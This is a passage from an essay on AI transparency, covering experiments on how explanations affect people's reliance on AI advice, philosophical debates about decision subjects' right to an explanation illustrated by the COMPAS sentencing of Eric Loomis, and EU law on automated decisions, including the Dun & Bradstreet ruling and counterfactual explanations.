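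van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 experiments, with mostly favourable results. Transparency tended to help people who were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it, usually without adding to their workload. But 12 of the experiments used people who were not experts in the job, typically students.

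One study in the review did test licensed nuclear plant operators, who responded faster to faults when the screen showed automatic activity next to the relevant component. When separate displays showed what an automated agent was doing across the whole plant, operators noticed fewer irregularities and checked less. The location of the information might explain the difference, but the agent also did much more of the work in that test.

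In a less encouraging meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies statistically, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. It may still help in some cases. An average over displays that help and displays that get in the way is of little use to designers, who need to know which kind they have built.

Explaining a system to people before they start using it can also help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people use an imperfect aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. When the instructions explained which facts the aid considered, people followed it more and did better. Following advice more often is an improvement when the advice is usually better than the person's own judgment, so a display should be judged by what happens when the advice is not better.

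### Explanations that persuade

Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2021. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system. The system was about as accurate as they were, so they could not gain much just by agreeing with it more often. They did better with its help than alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

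Language models have the same effect. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, when it added an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Readers can check a source or notice a contradiction, but a language model can write a smooth explanation, which offers neither, for almost any answer.

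### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to keep people from agreeing too readily with an AI system is to make them think first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this on 199 people in 2021. Some had to make a decision before seeing the system's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when it was simply shown with an explanation, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the most effective one.

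A 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues suggests that deciding first is not enough. They had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions on their own, then answer again after seeing a language model's advice. Some people saw a warning about relying on the model, others saw its uncertain passages highlighted, and others saw its reasoning without a final answer. These additions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model. In some cases, people became more confident after judging wrongly. In the terms used above, the additions seem to have changed people's bias more than their sensitivity.

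Asking people to decide before they see a model's prediction has another difficulty, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in a pilot for their third experiment. Participants gave an estimate for each apartment, then saw the model's prediction before moving on to the next. Those who could see the simple formula soon began to make first estimates close to the model's. They had learned to imitate the model, so their estimates were no longer an independent check on it. The researchers therefore collected all the first estimates before mentioning the model, but an employer can do this only once. A loan officer who has used a score for two years may "decide first" by guessing the score.

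### What it takes to disagree

Users can tell from a display that advice is wrong only if they know enough about the task. Someone pricing apartments needs to know that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms, which they can know without understanding formulas. If a bank hires less experienced loan officers because its system is now transparent, it may lose the people who could have used that transparency to spot wrong advice.

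Users also need time and attention. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, by Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera, treats judgment as a limited resource that is depleted by fatigue and stress and restored by rest. Experienced people need less of it for each decision. On this view, a military commander should consider handing a task to an opaque system if doing it personally would leave too little judgment for more important decisions. But setting the system's limits also takes judgment, so a commander who is already exhausted should put off using it if possible. Wood and Rebera do not say how to measure this resource, and people are often poor at noticing their own fatigue. Still, the idea is useful because designers tend to ignore how each extra chart uses some of the attention it is supposed to support.

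Even people with time and knowledge may see no reason to check. In a 2023 experiment by Isabella Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, more transparency helped people reject bad advice when they knew the aid was less reliable. It did not help when they knew the aid was more reliable, possibly because they did not look at the display closely enough. Van de Merwe and colleagues discuss the automation conundrum, in which the more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a failure. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, so that security staff regularly have something to find. A bank could add a few applications with known errors to a loan officer's queue.

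The experiments did not test whether people have the authority to disagree, since students and online participants could overrule the system without consulting anyone. But if a loan officer has to justify in writing every recommendation they reject and none they accept, agreeing is easier, whatever the screen shows. Wood and Rebera similarly point out that a person "in the loop", meaning someone whose approval or supervision the system needs, may still be unable to intervene. In high-frequency trading, for example, no human is fast enough.

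### Learning to handle a system

Practice might do more than displays to help people catch errors. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who use opaque systems in war or medicine should see themselves as *handlers*, like soldiers who work with dogs. A handler cannot see what a dog is thinking but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that trust depends more on this familiarity than on transparency. For example, pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist better understands why animals behave as they do.

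Handlers would be present while a system is trained, to learn what data it uses, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. Once it is in use, they would decide whether it suits a situation, refuse to use it when it doesn't, and take responsibility for the results. After a failure, they would help technicians find out what went wrong.

Wood acknowledges that AI systems differ from dogs. The same software can control many weapons at once, so one error can spread much further than one dog's mistake. An AI system may go wrong because of bad training data or enemy interference rather than fear, so its handlers have to watch for different signs than a dog's handlers do. People can also grow too fond of their machines. Wood mentions a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, even though robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

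More seriously, familiarity can create trust without improving predictions. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners don't know what their animals will do just because they trust them, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Trust is useful only when it rises and falls with a system's reliability. In the vehicle experiment, students trusted the aid more when it was more transparent, but they were no better at rejecting its bad advice.

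The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can develop reliable intuitions when a situation offers regular cues and they get good feedback on their judgments. A dog handler has both, since a dog's posture changes before it bolts and the handler sees at once whether it did. People who use AI may lack one or the other. A chatbot's wrong answers usually read just like its right ones, and a loan officer who uses AI may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. The handler also keeps working with the same dog, while developers may replace a model within months, and the new one can be worse at tasks the old one did well.

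The best part of the proposal is deliberately searching for failures. People in the apartment experiments practised only on ordinary apartments, so they could not learn how the model handled unusual ones. Someone who had spent an hour trying to make it fail would probably have tried adding bathrooms. A bank that rents a model cannot observe its training, but it can have loan officers make up difficult applications and see how the model responds. Nobody has yet shown that people trained as Wood suggests catch more errors than ordinary users, and Wood agrees that the question needs experiments. Until those are done, it is reasonable to use familiarity alongside transparency, but not as a replacement for it.

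### What different groups want

Developers can see more of an AI system than its users can. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, such as sources, privacy terms and independent audits, and reported whether a tool they used provided each one.

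| | End-users (250) | Builders (94) | Policymakers (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance, out of 100 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said the information was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Share whose needs current practices reflect "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Share who knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

*System cards* are documents in which developers describe a system's tests, limits and risks. End-users considered this kind of information important, but few had heard of system cards.

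The groups valued transparency about equally and differed mainly in how much of it they believed they had. The survey could not show how much was available. Smith and colleagues left out people who did not know whether a tool provided something, and 121 of the 400 could not say whether it had independent audits. Some end-users probably reported information as missing when it was only hard to find. The effect on them is the same, but the remedy is to make the information easier to find rather than to publish more. The researchers also recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts, so this group may not be typical.

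People's preferences also depended on the task. For a low-stakes question, all three groups most often chose sources, explanations and an indication of the model's confidence. When end-users imagined asking about their health, the share who wanted to know what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Builders choosing between models became more interested in audits, documentation and similar information.

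People sometimes want information that does not help them. An indication of confidence had one of the largest gaps between importance and availability, at 55 points for end-users, but accurate confidence labels did not improve the students' decisions overall. Sources are a safer choice, because end-users wanted them and people in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on wrong answers when sources were included. Developers should therefore ask people whether they like a new display, and also test it by including some wrong advice and counting how often people reject that advice. Neither test would cover the needs of a rejected loan applicant, who may never see the display.

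## Whether people are owed an explanation

The people with the most at stake in a decision often don't use the system behind it. A rejected loan applicant and a defendant whose judge reads a risk score before sentencing are both *decision subjects*, the people a decision is about. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone owes them an explanation, and why. The case of Eric Loomis tests their arguments well, because a judge sent him to prison after reading a score that nobody in the courtroom could explain.

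### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

In early 2013 Wisconsin charged Loomis with five crimes related to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but admitted driving the car later that evening. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, a corrections officer gave the judge a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the tool Rudin criticises. It rated three kinds of risk from one to ten, including violent reoffending, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

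Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused in July 2016. Writing for the court in *State v. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that it identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody has completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin. The report must also say that some studies raise the question of whether COMPAS rates minority offenders too high, and that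 COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

The court thought Loomis could check enough of the report. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and he could dispute any of them or argue that the score was wrong. But he could not find out how much each answer counted toward the score. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, he then asked the US Supreme Court to rule on the secrecy and on the use of gender and race. In 2017, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

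### Finding errors and bias

The simplest argument for transparency is that people should not suffer from mistakes that someone could have found, and mistakes in a secret formula are hard to find. In Loomis's case, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not know who was right, but it ruled against Loomis because it thought that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate either way.

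The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that people can detect discrimination without seeing inside a system, by comparing its results for different groups. ProPublica's reporters did this with COMPAS. They did not have the formula, but they compared its scores with what defendants went on to do. The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2017 comment on the COMPAS case, *State v. Loomis*, cites their finding that the system wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

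Part of that dispute is about what fairness means, and even the full formula could not settle that. Suppose a score labels some people "high risk" in two groups of 1,000. In each group, it labels 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it labels do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
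| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why this happens. The share of non-reoffenders who get the wrong label is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of labelled people who reoffend, and TPR is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels. If two groups have different values of *p* but the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must differ. Someone has to make a moral choice about which kind of equality matters more.

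Krishnan is therefore right that outsiders can find group disparities without seeing a system's workings. But Loomis could not learn from group statistics whether his own score was wrong. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the reasoning. Loomis might have agreed that he had 12 arrests but thought that COMPAS gave too much weight to old ones. To argue this, he would have needed to know how much weight they were given.

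### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision wrongs someone, somebody should be able to explain what happened and prevent a repeat. Opacity makes both harder. A judge who relied on a score can blame it, and the company that produced the score can reply that the judge made the decision. If the score comes from a neural network, even its developer may not know what went wrong. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

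Critics doubt that such gaps in responsibility exist. They argue that a bank that chooses to use an opaque system is responsible for that choice, and a court can make it pay compensation without anyone understanding how the system works. Buijsman accepts that this is an open debate but replies that finding someone to blame does not reveal how to fix the fault. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could easily guess the cause from the colour and shape, but most faults are less obvious. Buijsman also admits that explanations might help less than hoped, because developers often can do little except retrain the system on different data.

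In Loomis's case, the judge was clearly responsible for the sentence, but it was harder to establish how the score had affected it. The judge later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. But people are often wrong about what influenced them. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *State v. Loomis* warns that a high score could anchor a judge, who might then increase the sentence without realising why. Publishing the formula would not have shown how the score affected the judge's thinking. Requiring the judge to write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score would have provided better evidence.

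### Planning a life around the rules

Transparency might matter even if a system never made a mistake. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects applicants for all government jobs from a questionnaire. It is fair and chooses better than any team of people. Rejected applicants can ask for someone else to reconsider them, and the government takes responsibility for errors. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to study abroad or work for higher grades, or whether the job is worth giving up other goals for.

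Vaassen starts from the idea that people are autonomous when they can shape their lives through their own plans. Major decisions about jobs, education and insurance affect those plans, and people cannot prepare for them without knowing which factors count. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues similarly that people have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. They need to know the rules in advance to pursue their goals, and they need to know afterwards how a decision was made so they can get mistakes corrected.

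Vaassen thinks people need to know about reliable patterns in a system's decisions, such as that applicants without a degree almost never succeed. An explanation listing which of GOV-1's nodes had been active would be true but useless to an applicant. Researchers can look for these patterns by testing the system, without access to every weight.

This supports explaining individual decisions as well as publishing general advice. A bank could tell everyone that paying off debts usually helps, but as the example of the mortgage and the high income showed, good advice for most applicants can be bad advice for one of them. Vaassen also notes that one person may find it easier to get a better-paid job, and another to move to a different area, so applicants need several realistic options to choose from.

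The argument is strong for jobs and loans but weak for Loomis's sentence, so any claim he had to know how COMPAS worked needs another basis. COMPAS scores depended mostly on criminal history, which he could not change. The state also has no duty to help people plan their crimes around a risk formula.

### Public power

Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who hold power over others must follow proper procedures and have the authority to act, and that members of the community must be able to tell whether they do. The public cannot check this if officials cannot explain the tools behind their decisions. Officials therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the person concerned. This holds even if all their decisions are correct, because even a kind and competent ruler lacks legitimacy if they answer to nobody.

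Others think the public can judge a system without knowing its workings. Michele Loi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that organisations publish what a system is for, how its designers turned that aim into a technical goal, and how well it meets the goal. Buijsman, who has proposed a similar scheme, thinks this lets people object to a system as a whole but not to what it did in their own case. That may be enough for Lazar's purposes, since citizens can judge whether a tax is legitimate without checking everyone's tax bill.

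Wisconsin did not meet even this weaker standard. The state chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and four years later had not finished testing it on its own population. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the ruling but wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief about it, but the majority had refused without giving a reason. The public has little chance of judging a tool that the state's highest court approved without understanding.

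### Whether machines face a higher standard

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms demand more transparency from machines than from people. We can't inspect a judge's brain, and when a hiring committee explains that a candidate lacks experience, we don't ask what happened in its members' brains. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if we accept simple reasons from people, similar explanations should be enough for algorithms.

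Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that some situations justify asking more of algorithms than of people. Uwe Peters argues that people differ from algorithms because they often try to make their later decisions consistent with the reasons they have given. A loan officer who tells one applicant that their debts were too high has some incentive to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way, because a colleague might notice an inconsistency. The stated reason can therefore help predict the officer's later decisions, even if it was not the real cause of the first one. An explanation that separate software produces for a neural network does not influence the network's later decisions in this way.

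Peters's argument depends on people being consistent, and they often are not. Developers can also train a network to match its explanations more closely. But until someone has tested whether it does, an applicant has less reason to rely on a machine's explanation than on a person's.

Vaassen avoids the problem by applying the same standard to both. If a hiring committee has an unconscious bias against foreign-sounding names, the reasons its members sincerely give will not reveal it, and applicants need to know about the pattern just as they would with GOV-1.

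The comparison with people does not help to defend COMPAS. In Wisconsin a higher court can overturn a sentence if the judge did not explain the reasoning. A judge who claimed to weigh the evidence by a secret method would fail that test. Zerilli and colleagues have a good case against requiring organisations to explain every weight in a network, but courts already expect human decision-makers to disclose more than Northpointe did.

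### Reliability in place of explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Alex London used such examples in 2019 to argue that patients benefit more from accurate AI than from AI that doctors can explain, at least where medical experts don't understand the causes. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in trusting a medical AI system because it is reliable, even if nobody knows how it reaches its results. Insisting on an explanation could mean choosing a less accurate system and missing more diseases.

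In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) argues that reliability involves more than a high test score. He describes a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs, some of them of people convicted of or wanted for crimes. It separated "criminals" from "non-criminals" with a score of 0.954, where guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. But Durán does not count it as reliable, because he thinks reliability also depends on things such as expert knowledge and sound research practice, and experts have no good reason to think that facial features indicate criminality. People can only apply this test if they know what information a system uses, so judging systems by their reliability instead of their transparency still requires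 some disclosure.

COMPAS did not pass the kind of testing that makes people trust drugs. A New York study found its predictions satisfactory, but researchers in California could not recommend it for use on individuals in 2007. A 2010 California study found that its general reoffending scale reached the usual standard of 0.70 but its violence scale did not. Loomis's high rating for violence therefore came from a scale that had fallen short in California and that his own state had not tested. People who think a reliable system needs no explanation should object to this as strongly as people who want explanations.

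Buijsman replies that even a reliable system may not lead to better decisions, because people have to use it. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, because they put in less effort.

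These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they do not show that explanations would help, and in many experiments explanations have not helped. Buijsman concedes that outcomes give no reason to reject an opaque system if it leads to better decisions in practice. The remaining case for explanations rests on duties to people as individuals, such as giving them a way to challenge a decision.

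Buijsman proposes using opaque systems only where nobody will need to explain their output to someone it harms. One health insurer's software automatically pays claims that it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its help and so can give reasons to every claimant they reject. A bank could approve the clearest applications in the same way. The employees might still guess that the software did not score their cases highly, so the company should check whether they reject too many. Even so, this is the most practical proposal in the debate, because it keeps much of the benefit of an accurate system.

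Doctors may have their own reasons to want transparency even when a system is reliable. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who learns that an AI system recommended a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and finds a genetic risk that she had overlooked. If she had just followed the recommendation, this patient would have done as well, but she would have learned nothing to help the next one. Lim and colleagues present this chance to learn as a benefit to weigh against accuracy, not as something doctors must always have.

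### Reasons that justify a decision

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which lead someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which show that the action is right. In their example, John gives blood because he wants a free test for a disease he thinks he has. This reason explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk.

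They compare this to an appeal in court. The higher court asks whether the reasons in the written decision are sound, and does not normally try to discover what really moved the first judge. Likewise, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney needs to hear why that place is fair, given how urgently others need one and how likely each transplant is to succeed. A list of SHAP credits would not show this. Understanding a system does not make it just, either. If a simple, public formula lowered the priority of anyone who drove a red sports car, patients would trust it less once they understood it.

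A serious weakness of this view is that people can find respectable reasons for bad decisions. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that two years in a job is too short, while approving other people with the same job history. The applicant cannot detect this from the rejection letter. Someone would have to compare the bank's reasons across many cases, or test whether the decision changes when only the applicant's name does. A right to justification therefore works only if somebody checks that the organisation applies its reasons consistently.

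In one sense, Loomis received a justification. The judge cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and his lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. But either the score affected the sentence, in which case part of the sentence rested on something nobody could justify to Loomis, or the judge had no need to see it.

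David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2025) that people who make important decisions about others owe them proper consideration, both in how they form their beliefs and in how they act on them. Using an opaque system can violate this duty. A loan officer who rejects someone because of an unexplained score may be unable to tell whether it reflects anything relevant about that person. The wrong occurs even if the applicant never asks for an explanation, and sending one later does not undo it. This argument fits Loomis's complaint well, since the judge knew no more than Loomis did about how COMPAS had weighed his record.

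Decision-makers can meet this duty without understanding everything they rely on. Judges accept DNA evidence without being able to check the chemistry, but they can question an expert about it, and other laboratories can repeat the test. Northpointe kept its formula secret, which ruled out any similar check.

In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They distinguish several versions of such a right and conclude that the most plausible ones are either unnecessary or impossible to satisfy. An applicant who can get a wrong decision reversed may not also need an explanation of the neural network that made it, and if the network is too complex, nobody can provide one.

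An organisation that could have used a readable model cannot excuse itself for failing to explain a decision by pointing to the complexity of the model it chose. Northpointe could have explained COMPAS, because it knew its own formula. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is more convincing for systems that have no readable equivalent, and it is a good reason to make sure people can challenge decisions in other ways.

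### Contesting what one cannot understand

Walmsley's main alternative to transparency about how an AI system works is *contestability*, the possibility of challenging a decision and having someone review it. Organisations can easily tell people that they use AI, and why. Where they cannot explain how the AI reached a result, he argues, they can at least give people a way to dispute it. A patient can ask for a second opinion without understanding how the first doctor reached a diagnosis.

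How much explanation people are owed depends on what they want to challenge. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm listed four aspects of a medical AI system that patients should be able to contest: its data, its bias, its performance and its role in the decision. The last row of the table adds the system's reasoning, which Buijsman discusses separately.

| What someone might contest | What they need to know | What Loomis had |
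|---|---|---|
| Data | Which facts the system used | 21 questions and answers |
| Bias | Error rates for different groups | A disputed study from Florida |
| Performance | How accurate the system is for people like them | No completed Wisconsin study |
| Role in the decision | How the decision-maker used the output | The judge's stated reasons |
| Reasoning | How the system weighed the facts | Nothing |

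Only the last row requires transparency about how the system works, so people can contest a lot without it. But Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation when someone objects to the system's reasoning. One proposal lets people suggest a different rule and test whether it would work better than the system's, but this is difficult when nobody knows the system's rule.

Someone can also ask for a new decision, as applicants can with GOV-1. They do not have to find the error, because the reviewer starts again from the evidence. This works best if the reviewer does not see the original score, which could influence the new decision. People still have to decide whether to appeal, and if they know nothing about why they lost, they may give up on a good case or waste months on a hopeless one. Walmsley's proposal does not remove this problem. Those with money and confidence will probably appeal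 more often. An organisation can reduce this unfairness by reviewing a random sample of its rejections without waiting for complaints.

### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the belief behind many demands for transparency, that people who can see a system can hold it to account. They argue that information achieves little unless someone has the power to act on it. Disclosure can also do harm, for example by exposing private data or burying important facts in a mass of documents, and it can shift the work of finding, reading and interpreting information onto individuals. Ananny and Crawford also point out that an algorithm is only one part of a larger system that includes the people and organisations using it, so someone who looked only at the code would miss how those parts affect each other.

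The warnings that the Wisconsin court required are an example of disclosure without control. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *State v. Loomis* predicts that they will have little effect. They tell judges that studies have "raised questions" about risk scores for minority offenders but not how serious the problem is, so judges cannot tell how much to discount a score. Judges also face pressure to use risk-assessment tools, which some states require and many experts recommend. The comment argues that courts would do better to exclude assessments with secret methods, or to limit their use until there are more studies. Either step would protect defendants even if they knew nothing about COMPAS.

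Disclosure can still be useful even if Ananny and Crawford are right. ProPublica needed access to the records to compare scores with later crimes, and its findings reached the court in Loomis's case. But a defendant awaiting sentence doesn't have the time and skill that ProPublica's reporters had to analyse thousands of cases.

Warren von Eschenbach reaches a related conclusion in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021). He thinks that methods for explaining neural networks still leave them opaque to most people, and that making the organisations and people around a system trustworthy is a better way to build trust. Babic and colleagues make the same point with paracetamol. Scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain, but people take it because it has gone through trials and they trust regulators and doctors. They would stop trusting a regulator that did not care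 about patients' safety.

Institutions can be careless or too close to the companies they supervise. The public therefore still needs some transparency, but about different things, such as who tested a system, what the testers found, and whether they can stop its use. Most people can understand this more easily than a network's weights. Inspection by institutions also weakens the argument from trade secrets, because a company can show an inspector its formula without revealing it to competitors.

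## What the law requires to be disclosed

Much of the law on AI transparency specifies who can see what. In the European Union, someone refused credit by a computer can demand an explanation, while regulators can ask for documents the applicant will never see. Laws in California and New York focus more on what developers publish.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The strongest right for people affected by automated decisions comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. People can ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers disagreed for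 years about whether this entitled a person to an explanation of the decision in their own case.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the question. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, the company claimed that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her contradicted the rating by showing that her credit standing was very good.

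An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had sent CK nothing more. She went to a second court, which asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

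On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it reported to CK, it has to explain the difference too.

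The words "actually applied" matter to any bank that uses post-hoc explanations. A clear, plausible account that does not match how the model produced the score would seem insufficient, though the court did not discuss particular methods. The court also left some doubt about how much detail people can expect. According to the judgment, they must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which would help an applicant more, but press releases are not binding.

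Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. In Loomis's case, by contrast, the judges never saw how COMPAS weighted his answers.

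This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on authorities and courts understanding the material they review, and it can be slow. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract as far as CK did. The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court had found in CK's favour, and still left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must do.

### Explaining a refusal by changing the inputs

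The court suggested that a company could explain a decision by, for example, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, by running its model again with some of the facts changed.

Suppose an applicant has a monthly income of €2,400, debts of €9,000 and one missed payment in the past year. The bank's model gives a score of 52, and the bank approves applications that score at least 60. It tries some changes and gets these invented results:

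| What the bank changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | Refused |
| Debts fall to €5,000 | 57 | Refused |
| Debts fall to €3,000 | 60 | Approved |
| Income rises to €3,300 | 60 | Approved |
| No missed payment | 58 | Refused |
| No missed payment, and debts fall to €6,000 | 61 | Approved |
| A postcode on the other side of the river | 61 | Approved |

The bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €3,000 or less and everything else had been the same. The applicant can plan around this, or reply that they have already paid off most of the debt and the bank's records are out of date. Unlike a SHAP credit, the statement shows what would have to change. It is also true of the model itself, because the model scored the application with both the actual and the lower debt, but it does not show why debts count for so much.

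Since many different changes would lead to approval, the bank has to choose which to report. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed having software search for the smallest one. A simple version of the idea is to minimise

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{s_j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 60$$

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *x′* is the altered data, and *f* is the model's score. Each *s<sub>j</sub>* is a typical difference between applicants on fact *j*, which puts income and debt on a common scale. If incomes typically differ by €900 and debts by €4,000, then earning €900 more is a change of size 1, and owing €6,000 less is one of size 1.5. The software would therefore recommend a higher income. An applicant with savings might find paying off the debt much easier, so a useful letter would give more than one option.

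The last row of the table shows a bigger problem, because a letter that mentioned only debts would be accurate but would hide that a different postcode would have been enough to change the decision. The applicant might well want to challenge that, especially if the river separates two ethnic groups. A company that chooses its own counterfactuals can leave out the embarrassing ones. Regulators could prevent this by giving lenders a fixed list of facts to test and requiring them to keep the results.

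The advice can also go out of date. If the bank retrains its model while the applicant is paying off the debt, €3,000 may no longer be low enough. The bank should say how long the offer stands, or at least that it might change.

### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. But the right may not apply when a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence.

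The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI passed in 2024, is meant to help in such cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

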